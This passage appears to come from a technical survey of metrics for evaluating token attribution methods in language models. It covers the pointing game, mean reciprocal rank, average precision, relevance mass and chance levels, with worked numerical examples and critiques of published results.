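Hao's use of absolute values can also change the result. Method C gives "keys" 0.30 and "cabinet" −0.40. "Keys" ranks first by signed score, which gives C a hit, but "cabinet" ranks first by absolute value, which gives it a miss. A and B have no negative scores, so their results stay the same, and the choice of ranking alone decides whether C ties with A or with B.

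Ranking tokens by signed score puts first the one that pushed the model most towards "are" rather than "is". Ranking by absolute score puts first the one with the largest effect in either direction, which may well be the attractor if the sentence has one. With a contrastive target, signed scores are the better choice, because a method shouldn't lose points for correctly scoring the attractor below zero. Absolute ranking also handicaps only methods that can return negative scores, so it doesn't affect gradient norm, which is never negative.

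Poerner and colleagues rank by signed score, so their 86% for LRP on an LSTM can't be compared directly with Hao's 65% on the simplest sentences. Hao also points out that Poerner's networks were trained specifically to predict the verb's number, whereas Hao's is a general language model. In Hao's data, the scores of nouns and of "the" are negatively correlated (−0.73), so some of the misses on simple sentences may come from large negative scores on "The", which a signed ranking would have put last.

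### Ties and all-zero attributions

The definition assumes that one token has the highest score. When several tokens tie for the highest, the evaluator needs a tie-breaking rule, and the choice of rule can determine the outcome.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how ties can inflate pointing game scores in image classification. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the top score is on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP score whole patches of the picture, so they typically have about 1,000 pixels tied for first place and about 1,000 chances to hit. On one vision transformer, KernelSHAP scored 96.1% under this rule and LIME 89.7%. When one of the tied pixels was drawn at random, they fell to 83.3% and 69.3%. A variant of LRP, which has a single top pixel, stayed at 87.3% and rose from fourth place to first.

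The same thing happens in text when a method scores whole phrases and gives each token its phrase's score. If "The keys" gets the highest score, the lenient rule counts a full hit, even though the method did not distinguish "keys" from "The".

The fair way to score a tie is to give the average credit that a random draw from the tied tokens would earn. If g tokens tie for first place and e of them are evidence, the example scores e/g, which here is one half. In the top-k version with one evidence token, if that token is in a tie that crosses the cutoff, the credit is the number of top-k places left for the tied tokens divided by the number of tied tokens.

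An all-zero attribution is a tie among all the tokens. Its score, and that of a baseline that gives every token the same number, depends entirely on the rule:

| Tie rule | "The keys to the old cabinet" (evidence: keys) | "Katherine can't help" (evidence: Katherine) |
|---|---|---|
| Any tied token may count | 1 | 1 |
| Take the first tied token | 0 | 1 |
| Average over a random draw | 1/6 | 1/3 |

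The second rule is easy to adopt by accident, because NumPy's `argmax` returns the first maximum when tokens tie. On a test set where the evidence tends to come first, this rule rewards a method for scoring every token zero. Evaluators should also report how many attributions were all zero. Dropping them is worse than scoring them as ties, because each method would then be judged on a different set of sentences, probably the ones that were easiest for it.

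Some methods have no meaningful maximum. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) presents one that only marks each pixel as in or out. To score it with the pointing game, the paper adds up masks of four sizes and blurs the sum. Adding masks of different sizes would also work for text. Blurring is harder to justify there, since the word next to an important word may be irrelevant.

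If every score is negative, the highest one is only the least negative. A method that gives "keys" −0.1 and every other token −0.3 scores a hit under the plain definition, even though, according to its scores, "keys" pushes the model away from "are". Requiring the top score to be above zero removes such hits, and whether to require this should be decided before scoring.

### A recent use: finding the answer in a sentence

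The pointing game also works for token weights that don't come from an attribution method in the strict sense. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) trained a model to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Their model represents each token as a vector, and they use the vector's magnitude as the token's weight. If the weights work as hoped, "Paris" should have the largest weight in "The capital of France is Paris".

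The language model Mistral-7B gave 1,000 answers to trivia questions. The test used only the 232 that were correct and contained exactly one accepted form of the answer word for word. The top token fell inside that form in 167 cases, or 72%. A random token would do so 3.9% of the time.

With 232 examples, the margin of error on the 72% is about 6 percentage points either way, so the gap is far too large to be chance. But a random token is a weak baseline. Many trivia answers are names, so a rule that picks the first capitalised word that isn't in the question might do quite well, and comparing against that rule would better test how much the training added.

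### What a hit leaves out

The pointing game ignores the size of the margin. Method A scores "keys" above "cabinet" by 0.40 to 0.30, but 0.351 to 0.350 would also count as a hit. Method B misses by 0.05 and scores zero. Rounding could in principle change the result when margins are that thin, but Arras and colleagues found that numerical precision made almost no difference to their metrics.

The pointing game also ignores everything below rank k. B would still score zero at k = 1 if it had ranked "keys" last. Poerner and colleagues show two explanations of one Yelp review that both count as hits, although LRP concentrates its scores on a few words and LIMSSE scatters them over many. A reader would find the LRP explanation far more useful.

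The pointing game also ignores any evidence tokens beyond the top-ranked one. This doesn't matter when any one of them is enough, as with "She" and "her" in GECOBench. But it is a serious gap for the ordered-pair shortcuts, because a method that finds one token and misses the other still gets a full score.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version for images, after earlier work had found the original game too forgiving. It checks all the pixels above a threshold instead of only the highest-scoring one. Which method scores best then depends on the threshold. Guided Grad-CAM led when the threshold kept less than 67% of the map's total score, and the paper's own method led at 67% and above. The best method in text can likewise depend on k, so the evaluator should fix k before seeing any results.

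## Mean reciprocal rank and other measures of where the evidence ranks

Unlike the pointing game, reciprocal rank gives partial credit for a near miss. The evaluator sorts the tokens from the highest score to the lowest, finds the first evidence token in the list, and divides 1 by its position. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over N examples:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

Here rᵢ is the rank of the best-placed evidence token in example i. In the running example, A and C rank "keys" first and score 1, while B ranks it second and scores 1/2. Ranking by absolute value would lower C's score to 1/2 as well. A method that ranked the subject first, second and fourth in three sentences would have an MRR of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

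MRR is never lower than pointing game accuracy at k = 1, because every hit adds 1 to both sums. A miss adds nothing to the accuracy sum and at most 1/2 to the MRR sum, so a method that hits in 60% of examples must have an MRR between 0.6 and 0.8. The exact value depends on how highly the evidence ranks in the other 40%.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both the hit rate and MRR. Its benchmark contains 1,351 logs of AI agents at work, and the items to rank are whole steps, such as a user's instruction or a tool call with its result. One step in each log is labeled as the primary cause of the agent's action. The paper tests a form of erasure on 292 logs where the agent did what the user asked and the cause did not come immediately before the action. The method ranked the cause first only 12% of the time, yet its MRR was 0.51. Its average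 reciprocal rank on the misses was therefore about 0.45. Since third place scores only 0.33, the method must have ranked the cause second in at least two thirds of the misses. The hit rate alone would have made its rankings look much worse than they were, although ranking the cause second is not hard in logs this short.

### How steeply the score falls

| Rank of the evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
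|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 0.05. Falling from first place to second lowers it as much as falling from second to the bottom of an infinitely long list. MRR therefore depends mostly on how often the evidence ranks in the first few places, and it changes little whether a bad miss is at rank 20 or rank 200.

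This weighting was designed for search engines. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) traces it to a 1968 proposal by Cooper to score a search engine by the position of the first relevant document. Kantor and Voorhees later proposed using the reciprocal of that position, to emphasise changes at the top of the list and to model an impatient searcher who needs only one document.

The analogy with attribution is loose. Someone looking at a sentence with its words shaded by importance sees all the words at once, and may hardly notice whether "keys" is the darkest or the second darkest. The analogy is better for a developer who checks the top few tokens of many examples for anything suspicious.

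### Counting the tokens inspected

Yin and Neubig also report "probes needed", the number of tokens someone has to inspect, in order of score, to find the evidence. Their figures evidently count the tokens inspected before the first evidence token, which is that token's rank minus 1. They describe the measure as the rank itself, but an average of ranks can't be below 1, and many of their averages are, one as low as 0.034.

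For a single sentence, probes needed and reciprocal rank always agree on which method did better, since both depend only on the same rank. Their averages can disagree, as these two invented methods show:

| Method | Ranks of the evidence in five sentences | Mean rank | Mean probes needed | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 3 | **0.81** |
| E | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | **2** | **1** | 0.50 |

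D ranks the evidence first four times and far down the list once, while E never ranks it first but always ranks it near the top. D's one miss gives it the worse mean rank but lowers its MRR by less than 0.2.

Ferrando and colleagues left out the probes-needed measure, saying that it is closely related to MRR and gives redundant results. Yin and Neubig published detailed scores that can be used to check this. The scores cover eleven sets of BLiMP sentences, two models and seven sets of attribution scores: three methods, each in an ordinary and a contrastive version, plus random scores. This gives 462 pairwise comparisons between sets of attribution scores. Probes needed and MRR rank the pair in opposite orders in 25 of them, or about 5%. The best method differs between the two measures in 2 of the 22 combinations of model and sentence set.

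One of the reversals affects the question that Yin and Neubig set out to answer. On sentences like "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", with GPT-Neo, contrastive erasure has a higher MRR than ordinary erasure (0.517 against 0.444) but needs slightly more probes (2.120 against 2.024). Whether the contrastive target helped depends on the metric in two of the 66 comparisons between a contrastive method and its ordinary version, including this one.

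The claim is nearly right for BLiMP, and Ferrando and colleagues lost little by dropping the second metric there. It may not hold for longer texts. BLiMP sentences have only a few words before the one to predict, so the evidence can't rank very low. In a document of 500 tokens, a single rank of 400 adds as much to the total as 400 ranks of 1, so the mean rank could easily depend on a few very poor ranks, whose exact values hardly affect MRR.

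### Several evidence tokens

Like the pointing game, reciprocal rank gives a perfect score to a method that ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other fiftieth. Several other measures take all the evidence tokens into account.

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the m highest-scoring tokens that are evidence, where m is the number of evidence tokens. With one evidence token, it is the same as the pointing game. Arras and colleagues introduced it with the CLEVR-XAI images, where the evidence is every pixel of the relevant objects.

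Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that are evidence, where the evaluator chooses k. Recall at k is the share of the m evidence tokens that are among those k. If k is larger than m, even a perfect method can't reach a precision of 1. With three evidence tokens, for example, precision at 5 can't exceed 0.6. Bastings and colleagues avoid this by setting k to the number of shortcut tokens, which makes their precision identical to relevance rank accuracy.

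They also report how many of the top-ranked tokens are needed to cover all the evidence, for which the best possible value is m. Unlike reciprocal rank, which depends only on the best-placed evidence token, this measure depends only on the worst-placed one. Implementations should follow their description and not the printed formula, which removes the evidence from the top tokens when it should remove the top tokens from the evidence.

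The results for LSTMs show why both measures are useful. On the toxic-comment data with ordered pairs, gradient norm had a precision of 0.56, and a variant that averages the gradient's entries had 0.60. But the variant took 21 tokens on average to cover both shortcut tokens, compared with 13 for gradient norm. Bastings and colleagues take this kind of gap as a sign that a method ranks one of the two tokens at the top and the other much lower.

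On the two film-review datasets, gradient norm had a precision between 0.50 and 0.52 for every two-token shortcut. A method that always ranked one of the two tokens first and never ranked the other second would have about the same precision, but its MRR would be 1. With BERT on the toxic comments, gradient norm found both tokens of the ordered pair almost every time, with a precision of 1.00 and an average covering rank of 2.

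### Average precision

Average precision takes account of every evidence token. The evaluator goes down the ranked list, works out the precision at each position where an evidence token appears, and averages those values. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, write it as a sum over all n positions:

AP = (R₁ − R₀)P₁ + (R₂ − R₁)P₂ + … + (R_n − R_{n−1})P_n

P_k and R_k are the precision and recall at position k, and R₀ is 0. Recall rises by 1/m at each evidence token and stays the same everywhere else, so the sum equals the average described above.

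Suppose a text has twelve tokens, three of them evidence, and method F ranks the evidence 1st, 5th and 9th. The precision is 1/1 at the first evidence token, 2/5 at the second and 3/9 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 0.4 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.58. Method G ranks the evidence 2nd, 3rd and 4th.

| Measure | F (ranks 1, 5, 9) | G (ranks 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | **1** | 0.50 |
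| Relevance rank accuracy (precision at 3) | 0.33 | **0.67** |
| Recall at 5 | 0.67 | **1** |
| Rank needed to cover all the evidence | 9 | **4** |
| Average precision | 0.58 | **0.64** |
| Area under the curve, points joined by straight lines | **0.54** | 0.51 |

F scores higher on reciprocal rank because its top-ranked token is evidence, but G scores higher on the next four measures because all its evidence tokens rank near the top. F's result may be just as useful if any one evidence token is enough to explain the output, but G's is better if the output needs all three.

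The last row comes from the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cutoff moves down the list. Average precision computes the area under this curve using rectangles. Joining the points with straight lines instead reverses the result here. G's top token is not evidence, so its curve starts at a precision of 0, and the straight line up from there excludes much of the first rectangle. An evaluator who reports an "area under the precision-recall curve" should therefore say how the software computed it.

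With only one evidence token, average precision equals reciprocal rank. In an example from Abbasi and colleagues, the evidence word "Karla" ranks second, so the average precision is 0.5. Averaged over such sentences, their metric equals mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The two metrics differ on sentences like "This government alarms itself", where both "This" and "government" count as evidence.

Their method scores an input token partly by how strongly the token's representation inside the model favours a chosen output word. In tests on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scores for the word "plural" found the evidence better than any other method they tried, with an average precision of 0.50 at the seventh layer, although the obvious choice is the word the model has to predict, such as "writes". Scores for "plural" pick out words that carry grammatical number, but they don't explain why the model preferred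 "writes" to "write". Average precision, like every rank measure, doesn't distinguish scores that explain the model's preference from scores that only find the evidence.

Chen and colleagues use average precision for the part of their benchmark where several steps count as evidence. Some unsafe actions have an attack chain (further steps through which an attacker's influence spread) or an execution chain (the steps that carried the action out). For these they report recall at 3 and mean average precision, the mean of average precision over the logs. In one group of 30 attack chains, a method that scores each step by how much it raises the probability of the action had a recall at 3 of zero but a mean average precision of 0.165. No chain step ranked in the top three, but average precision also counts steps ranked lower. A log whose only chain step ranks sixth, for example, scores 0.167.

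The chains in this benchmark exclude the primary cause. If the primary cause stays in the ranking, a method that correctly puts it first can't rank any chain step higher than second, and can't score above 0.5 on a one-step chain. The fair procedure is to remove the primary cause from the ranking before scoring the chain.

### Whether reciprocal ranks can be averaged

Some researchers in information retrieval object to averaging reciprocal ranks at all. Diaz cites concerns that Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr raised about the measure in 2021, in work on whether evaluation measures form interval scales. Averages are meaningful on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, because equal differences stand for equal amounts, whereas only the order is meaningful on an ordinal scale.

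The objection to reciprocal rank is that it treats first place as better than second by exactly as much as second is better than never finding the evidence. Ranks give only an order, so the data don't support that spacing. The choice of spacing can change which method scores better. Method D has the higher MRR and method E the better mean rank. Both metrics preserve the order of the ranks within every sentence, so the disagreement comes entirely from the spacing. Mean rank also assumes a spacing, because it counts a fall from 1 to 2 as much as one from 101 to 102.

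Averaging reciprocal ranks makes sense if reciprocal rank measures how useful an explanation is. An explanation with the evidence in second place would then be half as useful as one with the evidence in first place, and MRR would be the average usefulness of the explanations. Mean probes needed is even easier to interpret, as the average number of tokens a reader would inspect before reaching the evidence. Both interpretations rest on an assumption about how people use attributions, which an experiment could test.

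Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. Contrastive erasure also has the higher MRR for GPT-2, averaging 0.65 over the eleven BLiMP sets, compared with 0.60 for ordinary erasure. So the method with the higher MRR helped people slightly more, but these differences are too small to show whether ranking the evidence second is half as useful as ranking it first, as MRR assumes, or nine tenths as useful.

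The objection matters when the spacing affects which method scores better. Evaluators can check this by counting the sentences on which each method ranks the evidence higher, which requires no assumption about spacing. D ranks it higher than E does on four out of five sentences. If the same method does better on this count, the MRR and the mean rank, the dispute makes no practical difference to the comparison. Otherwise, the evaluator has to justify relying on one of the three measures.

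### Ties between methods

Diaz objects that reciprocal rank often fails to separate good systems. If two attribution methods each rank the evidence first in 85% of sentences, they must tie on at least 70% of the sentences, so they can differ on at most 30%. In 15 sets of search-engine results, Diaz found that two systems had the same reciprocal rank for the same query between 15% and 81% of the time, depending on the set. Ties become more likely as the number of relevant documents grows, because each system is then more likely to rank a relevant document first.

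Diaz's remedy, lexicographic precision, orders methods by reciprocal rank unless their best-placed relevant items tie. It then compares the second-best items, then the third, and so on. Suppose method H ranks three evidence tokens 1st, 2nd and 3rd. F and H both have a reciprocal rank of 1, but H's second token is at rank 2 and F's is at rank 5, so H wins. The margin is the difference between the reciprocals of those two ranks, 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3. F still beats G because the comparison stops at the first difference.

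On the same 15 sets, this left ties in at most 5% of cases. It also made more differences between systems statistically significant on most of the sets, raising the share from 28% to 37% on one of them. A simpler version, which records only which system won and not by how much, did worse than reciprocal rank on five of the six web-search sets in one of the two significance tests. Diaz's summary that both versions outperform reciprocal rank therefore overstates the simpler version's results.

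For attribution, the remedy helps only when an example has more than one evidence token. The running example has only one, "keys", so A and C stay tied at 1. Only a measure that uses the scores themselves can separate them.

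## Relevance mass: what share of the attribution falls on the evidence

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of the attribution that falls on the evidence, depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Arras and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for the CLEVR-XAI images, alongside relevance rank accuracy. They add up the scores of the pixels on the relevant object and divide by the sum over the whole picture:

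mass accuracy = R_within / R_total

A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so most attribution methods return three scores per pixel. Arras and colleagues combined these into a single score that is never negative, so their formula did not have to handle negative scores. On questions about one object, LRP put an average of 85% of its relevance on that object, compared with 49% for the plain gradient. The objects covered less than 3% of the picture on average.

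Token scores can be negative. In their 2025 study of the Wikipedia sentences, Arras and colleagues count only the positive ones:

RMA = (sum of max(Rᵢ, 0) over the evidence tokens) / (sum of max(Rᵢ, 0) over all tokens)

Here Rᵢ is the score of token i. The evaluator computes the ratio for each example and averages the results.

### Three treatments of negative scores

An evaluator can count only positive scores, take absolute values, or divide the signed sum on the evidence by the signed sum over all tokens. A and B have no negative scores, so the choice affects only C's result.

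| Treatment | Calculation for C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **1.00** |
| Absolute values | 0.30 / 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.33 |
| Signed ratio | 0.30 / −0.30 | 0.40 | **0.45** | −1.00 |

C is the best of the three methods under the first treatment and the worst under the other two.

The positive part measures where a method finds support for the output and ignores whatever the method scores as evidence against it. This suits a contrastive target, because C isn't penalized for correctly giving "cabinet" a negative score. But C also isn't penalized for the doubtful −0.20 on "to", and wouldn't be even if that score were −20. The size of the support doesn't matter either, so C would still score 1 if it gave "keys" 0.001 instead of 0.30.

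Using absolute values penalises any influence outside the evidence. The −0.40 on "cabinet" is penalised twice as heavily as the −0.20 on "to", although the score on "cabinet" is sensible. Adding the attractor, "cabinet", to the evidence doesn't solve the problem, because B would then score 0.95, mostly for giving that word a large score with the wrong sign.

The signed ratio is the fraction of the total score that comes from the evidence, on the assumption that the scores divide up a fixed total. It can be negative or greater than 1, so it isn't really a share. It also becomes unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If C gave "cabinet" −0.09 instead of −0.40, its scores would add up to 0.01 and its ratio would be 30. One such sentence could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones in an average. Errors can also cancel, so a method that scored "keys" 0.30, "old" 5 and "to" −5 would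 get a perfect 1.

The positive part is the best default for contrastive targets. To check the negative scores too, an evaluator can compute the fraction of all negative attribution that falls on attractors. For C this is 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%, and the other third is the −0.20 on "to".

### When no score is positive

If no token has a positive score, the positive-part ratio is 0/0. This can happen even when the model prefers "are".

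If no token has a positive attribution, the simplest rule is to score the example 0, since no positive attribution reached the evidence. If every attribution is exactly zero, it is also defensible to use the share of tokens that are evidence as the score. With one evidence token among six, that share is 1/6, the same score that equal positive attributions would give and that the pointing game's random-draw rule for ties gives on average. Code that adds a tiny constant to the denominator returns 0 without an error message, so the evaluator should count these cases separately.

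Dropping examples with all-zero attributions favours the methods that fail most often. In the CLEVR-XAI study, Arras and colleagues discarded the pictures for which Grad-CAM, a method that highlights coarse regions, returned only zeros. This didn't change Grad-CAM's rank, since it still came last with a mass accuracy of 0.09, but it could change the order of two methods with similar scores.

### The dot product favours positive scores

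Yin and Neubig report a dot product, which is the unnormalized sum of the scores on the evidence. A scores 0.40, B 0.45 and C 0.30. Doubling all of a method's scores doubles its dot product, so raw sums are not comparable between methods. For example, an erasure score is a change in logits, while a gradient norm is a rate of change.

Their published figures evidently come from rescaled scores. Random scores between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so without rescaling, a single evidence token should get about 0.5 in a sentence of any length. Yet the random baseline scores only 0.155 on one set of sentences. They probably divided each token's score by the sum of the absolute scores in its sentence.

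Rescaling makes scores in different units comparable, but it still favors methods that return only positive scores. If a method returns random scores of both signs, its dot product averages about zero over many sentences, because the positive and negative scores on the evidence cancel. Random scores that are all positive can't cancel, so after rescaling their dot product averages the share of tokens that are evidence. Gradient norm would therefore score higher than gradient×input even if both did no better than chance at locating the evidence.

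The effect is large on sentences like "Katherine can't help herself", where few words precede the pronoun. These are the results for GPT-2:

| Scores | Dot product | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 0.528 | 0.718 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | **0.834** | 0.809 |
| Contrastive gradient×input | −0.019 | 0.791 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.603 | **0.964** |

Gradient×input ranks the evidence higher than random scores do, but its dot product is far lower than theirs. Erasure almost always ranks the evidence first, but its dot product is lower than gradient norm's. For GPT-2, contrastive gradient norm has the highest dot product on seven of the eleven BLiMP sets but the highest MRR on only two.

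Some of this gap may be real, since a method can concentrate its scores on the evidence without ranking it first more often. But the dot product can't separate a real difference from its bias, which is why Ferrando and colleagues dropped it. The positive-part version of RMA doesn't have this bias, because random scores give an average RMA roughly equal to the share of tokens that are evidence, whether or not the scores can be negative.

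### Why per-token accuracy fails

Per-token accuracy (PTA) uses only the sign of each score. It is the share of tokens scored correctly, meaning above zero if they are evidence and zero or less if they aren't. Arras and colleagues relate it to pixel accuracy, which measures how well a program has outlined an object in a picture.

| Attribution | Tokens with the right sign | PTA |
|---|---|---|
| A | keys | 0.17 |
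| B | keys, to, the, old | 0.67 |
| C | all six | 1.00 |
| Zero everywhere | all except keys | 0.83 |

An attribution that gives every token zero gets a higher PTA than both A and B, because most tokens are not evidence and zero is correct for those tokens. PTA is also too sensitive to tiny changes. If B gave "to", "the" and "old" 0.001 each instead of 0, its PTA would fall from 0.67 to 0.17, although the change would be invisible in a shaded sentence.

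A method whose scores are all positive is right on every evidence token and wrong on every other token. Its PTA therefore equals the share of tokens that are evidence, regardless of how good its scores are. This explains why gradient norm has a PTA of only 0.041 on BERT for the Wikipedia sentences, despite having the highest MRR of any method tested on that model. BERT's inputs there average 30 tokens, and 97% of the inputs have a single evidence token, so the expected share is about 4%.

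The results for the other models confirm the explanation. Gradient norm's PTA is 0.041 on both sizes of BERT, 0.153 on both sizes of GPT-2 and 0.127 on both sizes of Llama. The two models in each pair have different weights and gradients, but they share a tokeniser, so each sentence has the same number of tokens in both.

Methods with signed scores also do badly. Gradient×input has the highest PTA on all six models, between 0.50 and 0.61, but random scores get 0.50. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit rank the evidence far better but get 0.23 to 0.45. LRP's 0.231 on the larger Llama means 77% of tokens have the wrong sign. Evidence makes up 13% of tokens, so at least 64% of all tokens must be non-evidence tokens with positive scores.

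Arras and colleagues conclude that PTA rests on the false assumption that scores change sign between evidence and other tokens. "The" may well have a small positive effect on "are". It is reasonable to want that effect to be small, but PTA requires it to be zero or negative, so there is little reason to report PTA.

### Rescaling changes the share but not the order

Suppose an evaluator squares all of A's scores. "Keys" still ranks first and "cabinet" second, so the pointing game and MRR don't change. But squaring shrinks small scores relative to large ones, and A's RMA rises from 0.40 to 0.58. The table shows this and some other transformations that keep the order of the positive scores. For the powers, the evaluator first sets negative scores to zero.

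| Transformation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Square | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Fourth power | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Softmax of ten times the scores | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

B has a higher RMA than A on the original scores but a lower one after the scores are squared. When there is one evidence token, squaring raises its share p exactly when p exceeds the sum of all the tokens' squared shares. That sum is 0.275 for A, well below its evidence share of 0.40, and 0.455 for B, just above its evidence share of 0.45.

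Higher powers push the result towards 1 if the evidence has the highest score and towards 0 if it doesn't. In the limit, RMA becomes the pointing game. If a method ranks the evidence first in 80% of sentences, a high enough power alone could therefore raise its RMA to almost 0.80.

A softmax can move the share in either direction. When the scores are small, it makes them nearly equal and moves every method's share towards 1/6. It also turns C's zero and negative scores into positive ones, so C loses its perfect result. If the evaluator multiplies the scores by ten first, the softmax exaggerates the differences between them instead.

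This affects published figures. In the CLEVR-XAI study, Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour scores and reported the best one for each method and metric. Squaring the scores and adding them worked best for mass accuracy, while taking the largest worked best for rank accuracy. For the plain gradient, the best setting for mass also squared the gradient beforehand, so the final scores grew with its fourth power. LRP's scores were squared only once, and Grad-CAM's not at all, because it returns a single score per pixel. Choosing the best setting for each method is fair in one sense, but it puts the mass figures on different scales.

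Sharpening also makes RMA more sensitive to extreme scores. A few very high scores outside the evidence can make up most of the total, but they can fill only a few places in a ranking. Arras and colleagues accordingly found that mass scores varied more from picture to picture than rank scores, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.18 for the plain gradient.

Gradient norm for text involves a similar choice. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the squared L2 norm adds up their squares. If one token's gradient is (2, 2) and another's is (1, 1), the L1 norms are 4 and 2, so the first token has 67% of the total. The squared L2 norms are 8 and 2, so it has 80%. Unlike squaring the finished scores, switching norms can also change how tokens rank. Gradients of (3, 0) and (2, 2) have L1 norms of 3 and 4 but squared L2 norms of 9 and 8.

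Arras and colleagues tried both norms on the Wikipedia sentences and reported only the better results. On the smaller BERT, gradient norm has an RMA of 0.245, close to AttnLRP's 0.260. If the better norm there was the squared one, the scores may be close partly because squaring sharpened the gradient attributions but not AttnLRP's. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the form of every method's scores in advance. They can then square all the scores as a check, and if a difference in RMA disappears, they shouldn't give it much weight.

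### Credit for part of the evidence

RMA does not depend on how the attribution is divided among the evidence tokens. Wilming and colleagues chose it for GECOBench for that reason. In their example, the first two tokens of a four-token text are evidence, and the scores are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1. The RMA is 0.9, although the second evidence token gets no attribution.

If the model relies on "She" and ignores "her", a metric that required attribution on both words would give a faithful method a lower score. RMA does not require this, but attribution on words outside the evidence still lowers it by reducing the share that falls on the evidence.

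The abbreviation RMA is easy to misread here. In GECOBench, it stands for "relative mass accuracy", the mass accuracy on one model divided by the mass accuracy on an untuned BERT. This ratio can be greater than 1.

This leniency is a problem when the model needs all the evidence, as with the ordered-pair shortcuts. There, scores of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1 leave out half of the explanation, but they get the same RMA, 0.9, as scores of 0.45, 0.45, 0 and 0.1. RMA can't distinguish a method that correctly leaves out an unused word from one that misses a necessary word. If the evaluator knows the model needs every evidence token, the smallest share any of them receives is a useful second figure. It is 0 for the first set of scores and 0.45 for the second.

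The share can also be high when the ranking of the words is nearly unrelated to their importance. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify the relation between two things, such as a bridge that "crosses" a river, from a language model's internal state. They then traced each decision back to the words of the text. To test whether the classifier was merely reacting to typical vocabulary, they also scored each word by how characteristic it was of the predicted relation in a handful of examples.

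Across four models, between 47.5% and 49.1% of the positive attribution fell on characteristic words, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.095 to 0.115, where 0 means no relation. These figures are compatible because the mass measure counts every characteristic word equally, whether it is strongly or barely typical of the relation. If about half the words in a text counted as characteristic, random scores would also put about half their mass on them. Popovič and Färber used both measures, and treated an error as a likely case of reliance on vocabulary only if the mass was at least 50% and the correlation at least 0.30. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the errors met both conditions.

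Their figures show that a relevance mass of nearly one half means little without a second measure or a chance level for comparison. They do not test the attribution method, because the characteristic words were a suspected shortcut, not known evidence.

### Why a perfect method can score below 1

The highest RMA that Arras and colleagues found on the Wikipedia sentences was 0.407, for LRP on the largest GPT-2. In the same test, the subject was among LRP's top two tokens in 82% of sentences, but LRP also gave positive scores to many other words, and these added up to more than the subject's score.

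Some of those scores may be correct. Suppose that "keys" contributes 1.2 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", that "to" contributes 0.3 by marking "keys" as the subject, and that "The" contributes 0.1. A perfectly faithful attribution would have an RMA of 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. A method that wrongly gave all the credit to "keys" would score 1. A higher RMA can therefore mean a less faithful attribution once it passes the correct value, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

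In the CLEVR-XAI results, most of the relevance that fell outside the object in question was on other objects rather than the background. LRP put 85% of its relevance on the object in question and 96% on objects of any kind. For integrated gradients, the figures were 71% and 97%. The network under test compares pairs of positions in the picture, so the other objects do enter its calculation, and it may have to rule them out to find "the tiny cyan sphere".

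LRP's mass accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 0.85 to 0.90 on questions where the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999. Arras and colleagues suggest that an uncertain network spreads its relevance over several objects. The labels may also be incomplete, because they leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape. But on questions about colour, which only the object itself can answer, LRP reached just 0.87. It is unknown whether any method could reach 1 on these questions.

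A high score doesn't require a faithful method either. Wilming and colleagues included a baseline that scores each word by how strongly it is associated with the label in the data, ignoring the model and the rest of the sentence. It had higher mass accuracy than every attribution method on every version of BERT, because the data was built so that the words associated with the label are the evidence. But the baseline can't show whether BERT used those words.

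## Sequence length and chance levels

The chance level of a metric is its average value when attribution scores are random. It depends on the number of tokens, n, and the number of evidence tokens, m. Random scores would rank "keys" first one time in six in "The keys to the old cabinet", but one time in 500 in a 500-token document. A score that is excellent on a long text can therefore be no better than guessing on a short one.

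### Chance levels under a random order

Suppose every order of the n tokens is equally likely, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A top-k miss happens when none of the k highest tokens is evidence. There are C(n, k) possible sets of top tokens, and C(n−m, k) of them contain no evidence, so the chance of a hit is:

1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k)

For reciprocal rank, the best-placed evidence token is at rank r when one evidence token sits at r and the other m − 1 are somewhere in the n − r places below it. That happens in C(n−r, m−1) of the C(n, m) possible placements. Weighting each rank by its reciprocal gives the chance level of MRR:

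sum over r of (1/r) · C(n−r, m−1) / C(n, m)

With one evidence token, every rank has probability 1/n and the sum simplifies to H_n/n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

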